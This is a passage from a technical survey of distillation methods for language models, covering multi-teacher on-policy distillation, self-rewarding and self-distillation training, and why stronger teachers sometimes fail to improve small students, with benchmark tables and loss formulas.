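where $q_{d(x)}$ is the teacher for the field of prompt *x*, and α sets the weight of the reward. Suppose α is 0.2 and an answer is the only correct one in a group of four, which gives it a GRPO advantage of 1.73. A token with a score of −0.2 then gets −0.2 + 0.35 = +0.15, so training reinforces it although the teacher was less likely than the student to write it. This gives the student a way to improve on its teachers.

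| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

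The developers claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every field. Their scores support this for mathematics and coding, but on web search the student closed less than a third of the gap with the strongest teacher. In creative writing, where the strongest teacher was the student's own earlier version, the student got worse.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Xiaomi, compared the method with its alternatives under controlled conditions in *MOPD*. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained three specialists from it, one each in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They scored each method by the share of the gap between the fine-tuned model and the specialists that it closed, on average.

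| Method | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all three fields together | 88% |
| Adding each specialist's weight changes to the starting model | 86% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

Most of distillation's lead over mixed reinforcement learning comes from software engineering, where it scored 50.4% against 48.8%. The two methods scored almost the same on mathematics. Distillation came close to the teachers after about 25,000 samples of instruction following and 30,000 of software engineering, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each field. The distillation figures exclude the samples used to train the specialists. A clearer benefit is that teams can train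 specialists at the same time with different settings, and a failed run in one field does not delay the others.

The ranking may also depend on how carefully researchers tune the alternatives. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation did as well as the multi-teacher method, and merging weights recovered most of the gains. In another study it cites, the multi-teacher method beat averaging for models specialised in video.

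With routing, an update towards the mathematics teacher can damage the student's coding. Lin and colleagues therefore have every teacher score every answer. When the teachers' scores agree on whether a token should become more or less likely, the student moves in that direction. When they disagree, the student follows the score from the teacher for that field, unless the other teachers' scores point strongly the other way, in which case the token gets no score. Lin and colleagues report consistently better results in mathematics and coding than with ordinary routing.

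### How other developers use it

Zhipu AI uses distillation to repair the damage from successive stages of reinforcement learning. In the last stage of training described in *GLM-5* (2026), the final checkpoints of earlier stages serve as teachers, each on prompts from its own training. Because the advantage comes from a teacher rather than from comparing answers to the same prompt, the student generates only one answer per prompt. A batch of 1,024 answers covers 1,024 prompts, compared with 128 if the student generated eight answers per prompt.

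According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek went further and entirely replaced the previous model's mixed-task reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. Each specialist still goes through reinforcement learning with GRPO first. DeepSeek's researchers compute the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary because they consider the sampled-token version too noisy and often unstable. They say that distillation avoids the performance losses that come with merging weights or mixing tasks, but, like Zhipu's researchers, they report no scores from before and after this stage.

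Later models vary the recipe:

- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company Upstage, describes merging twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model. Its score on a test of Korean office work is 86.8, against 3.4 for the previous version, but the architecture, the data and the reinforcement learning changed too.
- *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists. The student learns only from the teacher's probability for each sampled token, and the developers switched off all outcome rewards.
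- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It uses reverse KL over the whole vocabulary.
- *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes four teachers and uses forward KL over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with all other tokens counted as one category.

The extra category in *Micius-Flash* makes the loss account for probability outside a short token list. In the earlier example, the teacher gave its top two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the student gave them 0.2 and 0.1, and rescaling made the loss zero. If the remaining probability, 0.1 for the teacher and 0.7 for the student, is included as a third category, the forward KL is 0.79.

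Some fields have no specialist teacher, and the student can lose some of what it knew about them while it trains on the other fields. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher for such fields when training Nemotron 3 Ultra. Xiaomi also included a frozen copy of the student among the teachers for its newer MiMo-V2.5, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026).

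### Running the teachers

A teacher has to be available throughout training. Ma and colleagues use several teachers and run each as a separate service. As soon as the student finishes an answer, the training program sends it to the right teacher, which scores it while the student writes others. They found that this added almost no training time. The scoring still requires hardware, however. Thinking Machines estimated that a 32-billion-parameter teacher used slightly more compute to score the answers than the 8-billion-parameter student used for its whole part of the training.

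Memory is a bigger problem with many teachers. At one byte per parameter, twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each would need 3 terabytes. DeepSeek keeps its teachers' weights in shared storage and loads them when needed. It also sorts the student's answers by teacher, so that each GPU holds at most one teacher's output layer in memory at a time.

Storing the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes about a billion numbers for a 7,000-token answer. DeepSeek instead stores the teacher's last hidden state for each token, the list of numbers from which the output layer computes the probabilities. It then recomputes the probabilities during training with little extra computation. In a model like MiMo-V2-Flash, the hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the same answer takes about 29 million numbers.

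Differences between programs can also distort the scores. Developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. For GLM-5, the generation program computes the teacher's probabilities and the training program computes the student's, so a token can get a nonzero score even where the two models are identical. Zhipu plans to compute both models' probabilities with the training program. Xiaomi compares the two programs' probabilities for each token the student generates and discards the token if they differ too much.

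## Models that act as their own judge or teacher

For a model to teach itself, the teacher copy needs some advantage. If the teacher had the same weights as the student and were given the same prefix, it would give every token a score of zero, and the student would learn nothing. The model may be better at judging answers than at writing them, the teacher may be given information that the student never gets, or the teacher may be an earlier checkpoint that still has abilities the student has lost.

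### Self-rewarding training

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that evaluating answers is often easier for language models than generating them. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right. It writes two answers to each question, and when exactly one is right, it picks that one 80% of the time. The preferred answers are then right 74% of the time and the rejected ones 46%, so DPO on these pairs favours correct answers. If the model chose at random, both figures would be 60% and it would learn nothing about correctness from the pairs.

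Yuan and colleagues at Meta introduced self-rewarding training in 2024. They had Llama 2 70B write new prompts and several answers to each, then grade the answers on a five-point scale. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair for DPO, and the improved model repeated the process. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test with a GPT-4 judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its judgements also came closer to human ones. But its answers more than doubled in length, and the test's judge tends to favour long answers.

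According to *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), repeating the process improves both the preferred and rejected answers until they are too alike for the model to learn from. In the example above, 48% of pairs contain exactly one right answer at first, but only 9.5% would if the model got 95% of questions right. The paper proposes taking the rejected answers from the initial model in every round.

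A model's judgements can also become less accurate during training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to a question. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as the model learned to give the same answer to every question. Self-preference adds to this risk when the same model writes and judges the answers.

A model can also write a brief about the problem before judging, as in *B-OPSD* (2026), where a frozen copy of the model reads the brief while scoring the student's tokens. The copy benefits from the extra computation, but the brief may be wrong.

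### Giving the teacher extra information

In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes an answer from the prompt alone. A copy of the same model then scores it after also reading some extra text *c*, such as the solution. The token score becomes

$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model's probabilities were fully consistent with one another, Bayes' rule would give this score a second meaning:

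$$A_t = \log \frac{P(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(c \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token would score well to the extent that it made the extra text more predictable.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with Qwen3-8B. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the student's function returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." A copy of the model acting as teacher reads the prompt and the feedback, then scores the student's existing code.

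Most of the tokens get scores close to zero, because the feedback doesn't affect them. The student and teacher disagree after `n`, where the code should close the bracket instead of adding 1. Suppose the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.95 and the closing bracket 0.04, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.90. The plus sign then scores −2.94 and the bracket +3.11. A loss that covers many possible tokens uses both scores, even though the student never wrote the bracket there. GRPO, by contrast, would penalise all the tokens of the failed answer equally.

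*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to learning from demonstrations. The three methods appeared within weeks of each other and differ mainly in the teacher's input.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Hübotter and colleagues | Shenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | OPSD | SDPO | SDFT |
| What the teacher reads | A reference solution | Error messages and test results, a successful answer by the student, or both | A demonstration of a good answer to the prompt |
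| Loss | Forward KL, with very large terms clipped | Jensen-Shannon divergence over 100 tokens, plus a category for the rest | Forward KL in practice, though the theory uses reverse KL |
| Teacher's weights | Frozen at the start | A slow-moving average of the student's | A slow-moving average of the student's |
| Main comparison | GRPO | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |

OPSD raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B on three mathematics competitions from 37.1% to 42.5% in 100 steps, while GRPO reached 37.7% at its best. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, OPSD scored 61.4% and 63.4% at step 100, below GRPO's best of 62.7% and 64.0%. It scored higher than GRPO on these models, by about one point, only when the researchers also took its best results during training. OPSD's main advantage is that it generates fewer tokens in training. It used one rollout of 1,024 tokens per problem, whereas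 GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from the same dataset lowered all three models' averages.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Training and testing used the same 131 problems, with extra test cases held back, so the result is weak evidence of how well SDPO works on new problems. On science questions and tool use, where the test questions were new, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO did better in biology.

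Some of SDPO's benefit comes from the content of the feedback. The method still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged each answer's token scores into a single number. The student reached 39.9% on the programming problems with only error messages and test results, 42.6% with only a successful earlier answer, and 48.3% with both. Error messages are useful even when every answer in a group fails, a case in which the student learns nothing from GRPO.

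SDFT can teach facts as well as skills. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on articles about natural disasters from 2025, after the model's training data ended. After SDFT, the model gave fully correct answers to 89% of questions about them, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that drew on the new facts only indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning.

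A self-teacher also has to be able to use the extra text well. On science questions, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. But OPSD's largest gain was on its smallest model, so model size alone doesn't determine whether the method helps. A full reference solution may be easier for a small model to use than an error message.

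### When the teacher knows too much

After SDFT, students sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." even though they had been given no text. They had copied the phrasing from the teacher, which had been given one. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed the phrase, but Shenfeld and colleagues call this a heuristic fix. The Python example has a more fundamental form of the problem. Nothing in the prompt says to leave out n, so the student can only learn to leave it out without being asked.

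*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that the objective itself is flawed, because a student without the extra text can never fully match a teacher that has it. Suppose two methods look equally promising from a problem's wording, and only the solution shows which one works. The teacher, which sees the solution, gives that method a probability of 0.9. Over many such problems, a student does best by giving each method 0.5, which leaves a forward KL of 0.37. The student could reduce this on the training problems by memorising them, but that wouldn't help with new ones. It can still copy anything the teacher does regardless of the solution, such as proceeding without hesitation.

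In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of hesitation. They gave 100 mathematics problems to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and counted its uses of ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model read | Correct answers | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
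|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The problem and a solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The problem and a solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The model used fewer doubt words partly because its answers were shorter, but the rate also fell, from 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than five. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its AIME 2024 score fell only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when it had written those answers without help, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them with the full solution in view.

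On-policy training did not prevent the damage. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, SDPO lowered performance by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, another competition. GRPO improved both slightly. To test the cause, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten doubt words. Answers again became shorter and performance fell, though less than under SDPO. This shows that suppressing such words can do harm, but not whether the harm comes from losing the words themselves or the checking and extra reasoning that usually follow them.

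An earlier paper by the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), prompted models to reason without expressing doubt and fine-tuned them on their own correct answers. AIME 2024 scores fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another, drops of only two and four problems.

Self-distillation had worked well in chemistry, and Kim and colleagues attribute its weaker results in mathematics to the greater variety of problems. The chemistry set has six main types of question, which appear in both training and testing. The mathematics set has about 14,000 different problems, and the test problems came from elsewhere. When the researchers trained on 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly scored well on them with answers up to eight times shorter, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. On outside tests, the smaller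 training sets lowered scores the most, and even the full set left the student below its starting point.

OPSD's gains in mathematics seem to contradict this, but two of its design choices may explain them. Zhao and colleagues found that teacher and student disagreed most on stylistic words rather than mathematical content, and they clipped those words' contribution to the loss. They also trained for only 100 steps. Even so, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 43.9% at step 50 to 41.1% at step 100. *Self-Distilled RLVR* describes early gains followed by collapse as the usual pattern. *CEPO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that OPSD and SDPO both ended below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

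### Limiting what the student copies

The simplest correction is to give the teacher less information. When Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solution, SDPO harmed the student less, though the student still ended below its starting point. This may be why SDFT helped a reasoning model on medical questions, where the demonstrations contained no reasoning. The model's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, and its answers stayed almost as long as before. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also challenges always showing the teacher the complete solution.

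Freezing the teacher helps too. If its weights follow the student's, a more confident student makes the teacher more confident, and the teacher then trains the student to be more confident still. Kim and colleagues found that even a slow update made the loss worse. On programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues found that slow updates did slightly better than a frozen teacher (49.3% against 48.8%). But a teacher that copied the student's weights at every step reached only 36.1% before training diverged.

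*Self-Distilled RLVR* makes a larger change. A check of the final answer decides whether to reinforce or discourage an answer, and the teacher only adjusts by how much at each token. In its simplest form, each token's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = A \cdot \text{clip}\big(e^{\,\text{sign}(A)\,s_t},\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon\big)$$

where *A* is the answer's GRPO advantage and $s_t$ is the token score. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the teacher is twice as likely as the student to write a token. In a right answer with an advantage of +1, the token gets +1.2. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, it gets −0.8. The teacher's preference can soften a penalty but never turn it into a reward. Like GRPO, the method learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

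Other proposals keep the teacher's probabilities as a target but reduce their influence. *iSDFT* (2026) criticizes SDFT for treating the teacher as the complete solution at each token when it could serve only as a direction of improvement. *DemoPSD* (2026) varies the teacher's influence according to how much the two copies' predictions differ. Its policy kept 33% to 98% more entropy than SDPO's, meaning it spread probability over more alternatives.

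In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher rewrites the student's answer before distillation. Qwen3-8B trained this way solved 9 of 23 problems that it had failed in 16 attempts before training, nearly twice as many as it solved with the best method that left the answers unchanged. But the teacher still reads the solution while rewriting, so the rewritten answer could also lack the doubt that a student needs.

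### An earlier checkpoint as the teacher

A model can lose old abilities when it learns something new, and a copy saved beforehand still has them. Thinking Machines tested this while building an assistant for answering questions about the company's internal documents. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well. One version trained on documents alone. Another trained on 70% documents and 30% general conversation, in which the original Qwen3-8B wrote the answers to preserve its behaviour.

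The original model then served as the teacher for the mixed version, with general prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on the 70–30 mixture | 36% | 79% |
| Mixture, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixture had lost on instruction following. The score on document questions also rose, although the teacher, which was the original model, had almost no information about the documents. The student may already have learned those facts and become better at using them to answer questions. The choice of prompts probably mattered, because on questions about the documents the teacher would have rewarded answers that matched its own guesses.

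Fine-tuning a model on its own answers did not preserve its behaviour in an experiment by Thinking Machines, which had Qwen3-32B answer general prompts and then fine-tuned it on those answers. The model's instruction following got worse at every learning rate large enough to be of practical use.

The company's tentative explanation is sampling noise. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. Four samples split evenly only 37.5% of the time, and any other batch overrepresents one token. Supervised fine-tuning on such a batch makes that token more likely, so the model moves away from the version that wrote the answers, and its training data is no longer on-policy. On-policy distillation avoids this because whichever token the student samples scores zero as long as student and teacher give it the same probability.

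The damage from such fine-tuning varies. The model that Kim and colleagues trained on 800 of its own unaided answers changed little in mathematics. Distilling from an earlier checkpoint doesn't always repair all the damage. When Shenfeld and colleagues tried this after supervised fine-tuning on new skills, it restored only part of what the model had lost across general knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction following. Models trained with SDFT, which keeps them close to the original model while they learn the new skill, lost less during training.

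## Why a stronger teacher can fail to improve a student

Some students learn almost nothing from a stronger model, and some improve with the help of a weaker one, so the strongest model available, though a natural choice, may not be a good teacher.

### The capacity gap

Improving a teacher usually improves its student, but only up to a point, after which a better teacher produces a worse student. This effect is called the capacity gap. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured it in students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They pretrained each student on ordinary web text to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, then scored it by its cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability it gave to the actual next token.

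The teacher's size and the amount of text it was trained on affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy. A small teacher trained for a long time was therefore as useful as a large one trained briefly if both predicted text equally well. As teachers got better, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew in every case, which means the students copied their teachers less closely. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap is one of learning capacity, which includes both what a network can represent and how well training can find it. A difference in size is only one possible cause of such a gap.

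Small models have similar trouble learning from written reasoning. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger models' answers. Mixing long answers with short ones, or answers from larger and smaller models, worked better than using either kind alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which small students got sharply worse after training on even a small amount of long reasoning.

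All of these students learned off-policy, but small students also lag behind in on-policy distillation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 students on reasoning data and then distilled each from Qwen3-8B, which averaged 67.1% on four mathematics competitions.

| Student | Before distillation | After distillation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 20.1% | 20.9% | 0.8 |
| 4B | 47.0% | 50.8% | 3.8 |
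| 8B | 52.9% | 58.1% | 5.1 |

The smallest student gained the least, although it had the most to learn. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) also found that smaller students stayed further below their teachers. The gains came from problems that the student could already solve in some of its attempts. In Qwen's own experiment, by contrast, distillation also raised the chance that at least one of 64 answers was right.

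The best teacher can depend on the student. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared teachers by how well their signals aligned with success on the task. For a 0.6-billion-parameter student, a copy of the student that was given a correct solution scored two to three times as high as any external teacher. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the larger Qwen3-8B was the best teacher on one of the tests.

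### One student and two teachers

The best-known failure, which size alone cannot explain, comes from *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li et al., April 2026). The student was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers. One teacher was R1-Distill-7B, a larger model made with the same recipe. The other was JustRL-1.5B, the student itself after further reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-7B scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B on the mathematics tests.

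The student closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher's score when the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, but did not improve at all when it was R1-Distill-7B. JustRL-1.5B is the same size as the student and scores almost as well as R1-Distill-7B, so a network of that size can reach that level. Similarly, a 7-billion-parameter student learned from a model of its own size that had received further reinforcement learning, but hardly at all from R1-Distill-14B.

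*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* repeated the comparison and added others. The last column of the table shows the largest drop in reverse KL from its starting value over 200 updates.

| Student | Teacher | How the teacher differs | Gain in points | Share of gap closed | Fall in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Student after RL | 12.0 | 70.7% | 96.3% |
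| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-7B | Larger, with RL | 6.3 | 20.2% | 37.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Larger | 2.8 | 15.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | Larger, with RL | 22.8 | 47.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Larger | 2.1 | 14.3% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (code) | Qwen3-4B-RL-Code | Student after RL | 7.7 | 77.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (code) | Qwen3-14B | Larger | 0.8 | 13.0% | 40.5% |

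Here the student did learn a little from R1-Distill-7B, but teachers that were only larger closed no more than 16% of the gap, while all the others closed at least 20%.

Li and colleagues propose that, for distillation to succeed, the teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and have abilities beyond what the student has already seen in training. They argue that R1-Distill-7B fails the second condition because it learned from the same data as the student and only fits that data better.

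Their evidence for compatibility comes from another pair of teachers with roughly equal scores. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had no post-training. It learned more from a 4-billion-parameter model whose only post-training was GRPO than from the finished Qwen3-4B. However, the researchers had trained the GRPO teacher on the same problems they then used for distillation. They later found that this overlap helps by itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compatibility.

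### Reverse distillation

Li and colleagues then made JustRL-1.5B the student and used its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, R1-Distill-1.5B, as the teacher. The student fell back almost exactly to that checkpoint's level. This is the expected result, because on-policy distillation moves a student towards its teacher whether or not the teacher is better.

The result with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher was more surprising. This model scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, yet the student fell to the same level along a nearly identical path. The researchers conclude from the training curves that the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter teachers give almost the same probabilities on the prefixes the student reaches.

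The two teachers' predictions must differ somewhere, because the larger teacher solves many more problems. Its advantage may lie in a small number of tokens, or in predictions that a 1.5-billion-parameter student could not learn in this training. The experiment shows that a teacher's test score is a poor predictor of how well its student will do, but not why the larger teacher's extra skill failed to transfer.

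### Overlap between likely tokens

To track compatibility during training, Li and colleagues take the 16 most likely tokens of each model at every prefix and compute the share that appear in both lists:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{|S_t^{\text{student}} \cap S_t^{\text{teacher}}|}{16}$$

In the successful run with JustRL-1.5B, overlap rose from about 72% (11–12 shared tokens) to above 91% (14–15). In the run with R1-Distill-7B, it hardly changed. Training on only the shared tokens worked nearly as well as training on the student's whole list, while training on only the rest of that list worked much worse. This result follows largely from the objective, because reverse KL weights tokens by probability and the shared tokens carry nearly all of the probability.

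Overlap between teacher and student at the start of training is a poor predictor of whether distillation will succeed. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, the successful teacher, JustRL-1.5B, started further from the student than the failing one, R1-Distill-7B, with a reverse KL of 0.455 at the first step compared with 0.136. A low starting divergence can mean that the models are compatible, or that the student has little left to learn from this teacher.

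Training can also fail completely while overlap stays high. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended its answers with one special marker and its teacher used another. Training made the student less likely to write its own marker, but the student almost never wrote the teacher's marker and so never learned to use it. Its answers became long and repetitive, yet its overlap with the teacher stayed high because the teacher also tends to continue repetitive text. Zhang and colleagues call this spurious agreement. It disappeared when they gave both models the same marker or left the markers out of the loss.

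### What counts as new knowledge

The new-knowledge condition could mean that the teacher must know the answers to more of the training problems. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* tested this with two possible teachers for the same student, using one set of 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved and another set that neither had solved. The table shows how much the student's average score changed on six sets of competition problems.

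| Student | Teacher | Both teachers right | Both teachers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | +1.2 |

Whether the teachers had solved the problems made little difference. The researchers labelled each problem based on one attempt per teacher, so a teacher might have solved some of the "wrong" problems on another try. Even so, the results suggest that the student learns a way of working rather than answers to specific problems.

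The paper proposes that part of this is spreading probability over alternatives at the right points in an answer. In one of its examples, the student puts most of its probability on "point", while the teacher spreads its probability over "let" and "suppose", which could begin another line of reasoning. The researchers measure this spread by the entropy of each next-token distribution, which is high when many continuations are plausible under the model. They then compute the correlation between the student's and teacher's entropies along an answer.

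This correlation rose with the student's scores in successful runs, but in failing runs it started high and soon stopped rising. The researchers also built artificial teachers by giving one teacher the entropy pattern of another while preserving the first teacher's preferences among tokens. A successful teacher's pattern was enough to improve the student. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause directly.

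### Signals that fade early

If R1-Distill-7B had nothing to teach, the student should match it quickly. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, however, about two thirds of the original reverse KL remained when progress stopped. The paper describes the speed of learning with an idealised equation for very small update steps:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -2\mu(1+\alpha)L, \qquad \mu = \frac{\|g\|^2}{2L}$$

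*L* is the remaining reverse KL, and *g* is its gradient with the student's prefixes held fixed. The signal strength, μ, is the squared size of *g* relative to *L*. α describes how learning is affected as the student starts to reach different prefixes. A positive α speeds up learning, and an α of −1 or below stops it. If μ falls to a tenth of its value, the same proportional fall in loss takes ten times as long.

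With teachers made from the student by reinforcement learning, the estimated μ declined gradually while the loss fell by more than 90%. With larger teachers, μ dropped about tenfold while over 60% of the loss remained. The change in prefixes does not explain the plateau in the coding run, where $1+\alpha$ was positive at 19 of 20 checkpoints. It may have contributed to the plateau in the mathematics runs with larger teachers, where $1+\alpha$ was positive at only 12 or 13 of 20 checkpoints.

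These measurements show that learning slows down, but not why the gradient weakens. They also include noise from small batches. The paper proves that a student can approach a teacher whose weights are close enough to its own, provided the differences lie mostly in directions that training corrects quickly. That could explain why JustRL-1.5B, whose weights differ from the student's by 0.5%, succeeded as a teacher. The proof does not cover teachers of a different size from the student.

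The researchers suggest that learning from a larger teacher may require bigger internal changes in the student than distillation makes. Distillation changed the student's weights by less than 0.1% in all their runs. But that includes the successful runs, and nobody has yet tested whether higher learning rates or longer training would help.

### Tokens the student rarely writes

The student's own probability for a token scales the training update for that token, so a student can fail to learn the very tokens where it differs most from its teacher. Zhang and colleagues measure this problem by coverage, the total probability that the student gives to the teacher's preferred tokens. These are the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the teacher's probability. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, R1-Distill-1.5B had high coverage and learned well. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had much lower coverage,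 and at some prefixes where its predictions were confident and far from the teacher's, they moved even further away.

Updates at different tokens also interfere with each other because they change the same weights. When Zhang and colleagues updated the model on one token alone, that token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its score, but in normal training it did so only about half the time. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such interference explains the failure with R1-Distill-7B, where token scores were large but gradients stayed small. Zhang and colleagues found interference across several pairs of models, so one cannot tell success from failure by its presence alone.

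### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations imply different choices of teacher. Choosing by initial overlap favours a teacher that already resembles the student, while choosing by the entropy measure favours one whose pattern of uncertainty differs from the student's, because the gain comes from closing that difference. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, the entropy measure correctly predicted the best teacher for both students and did better than overlap, teacher size or teacher performance. The result is promising, but two students are too few to establish a reliable rule.

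*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that the best was neither the strongest nor the easiest to imitate. The paper attributes a teacher's success to informativeness, which is how well the teacher's token scores separate the student's right answers from its wrong ones. But in the comparison by Li and colleagues, the failing teacher separated them slightly better than the successful one, so informativeness cannot be sufficient.

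The most consistent predictor of success in these experiments is whether the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, but the explanation for this is still a hypothesis. Nearly all the evidence comes from small Qwen models on mathematics, with a few runs on code.

### A weaker teacher that helps

Imitating a weaker teacher usually makes a student worse. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, distilled JustRL-1.5B into R1-Distill-7B, and the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the teacher's 51.3%. Their alternative is to pass on only what reinforcement learning changed in the small model. In Direct On-Policy Distillation, each token's reward is

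$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the two policies are the small model after and before reinforcement learning. A penalty with weight α (unrelated to the α above) keeps the student near its own starting point $\pi_S$. For whole answers, the ideal result is

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_S \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}}{\pi_{\text{before}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

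Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of a good step from 0.2 to 0.4, and the larger student already gives that step 0.6. Imitating the small model would lower the student's probability to 0.4. With α at 1, Direct On-Policy Distillation instead doubles the weight of the good step and multiplies the weight of the alternative by 0.75. After rescaling, the good step's probability is 0.8.

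The researchers applied the change from R1-Distill-1.5B to JustRL-1.5B to three students:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, before and after RL | 28.5% to 51.3% | 24.0% to 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% to 58.3% | 36.8% to 43.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% to 77.6% | 65.6% to 68.8% |
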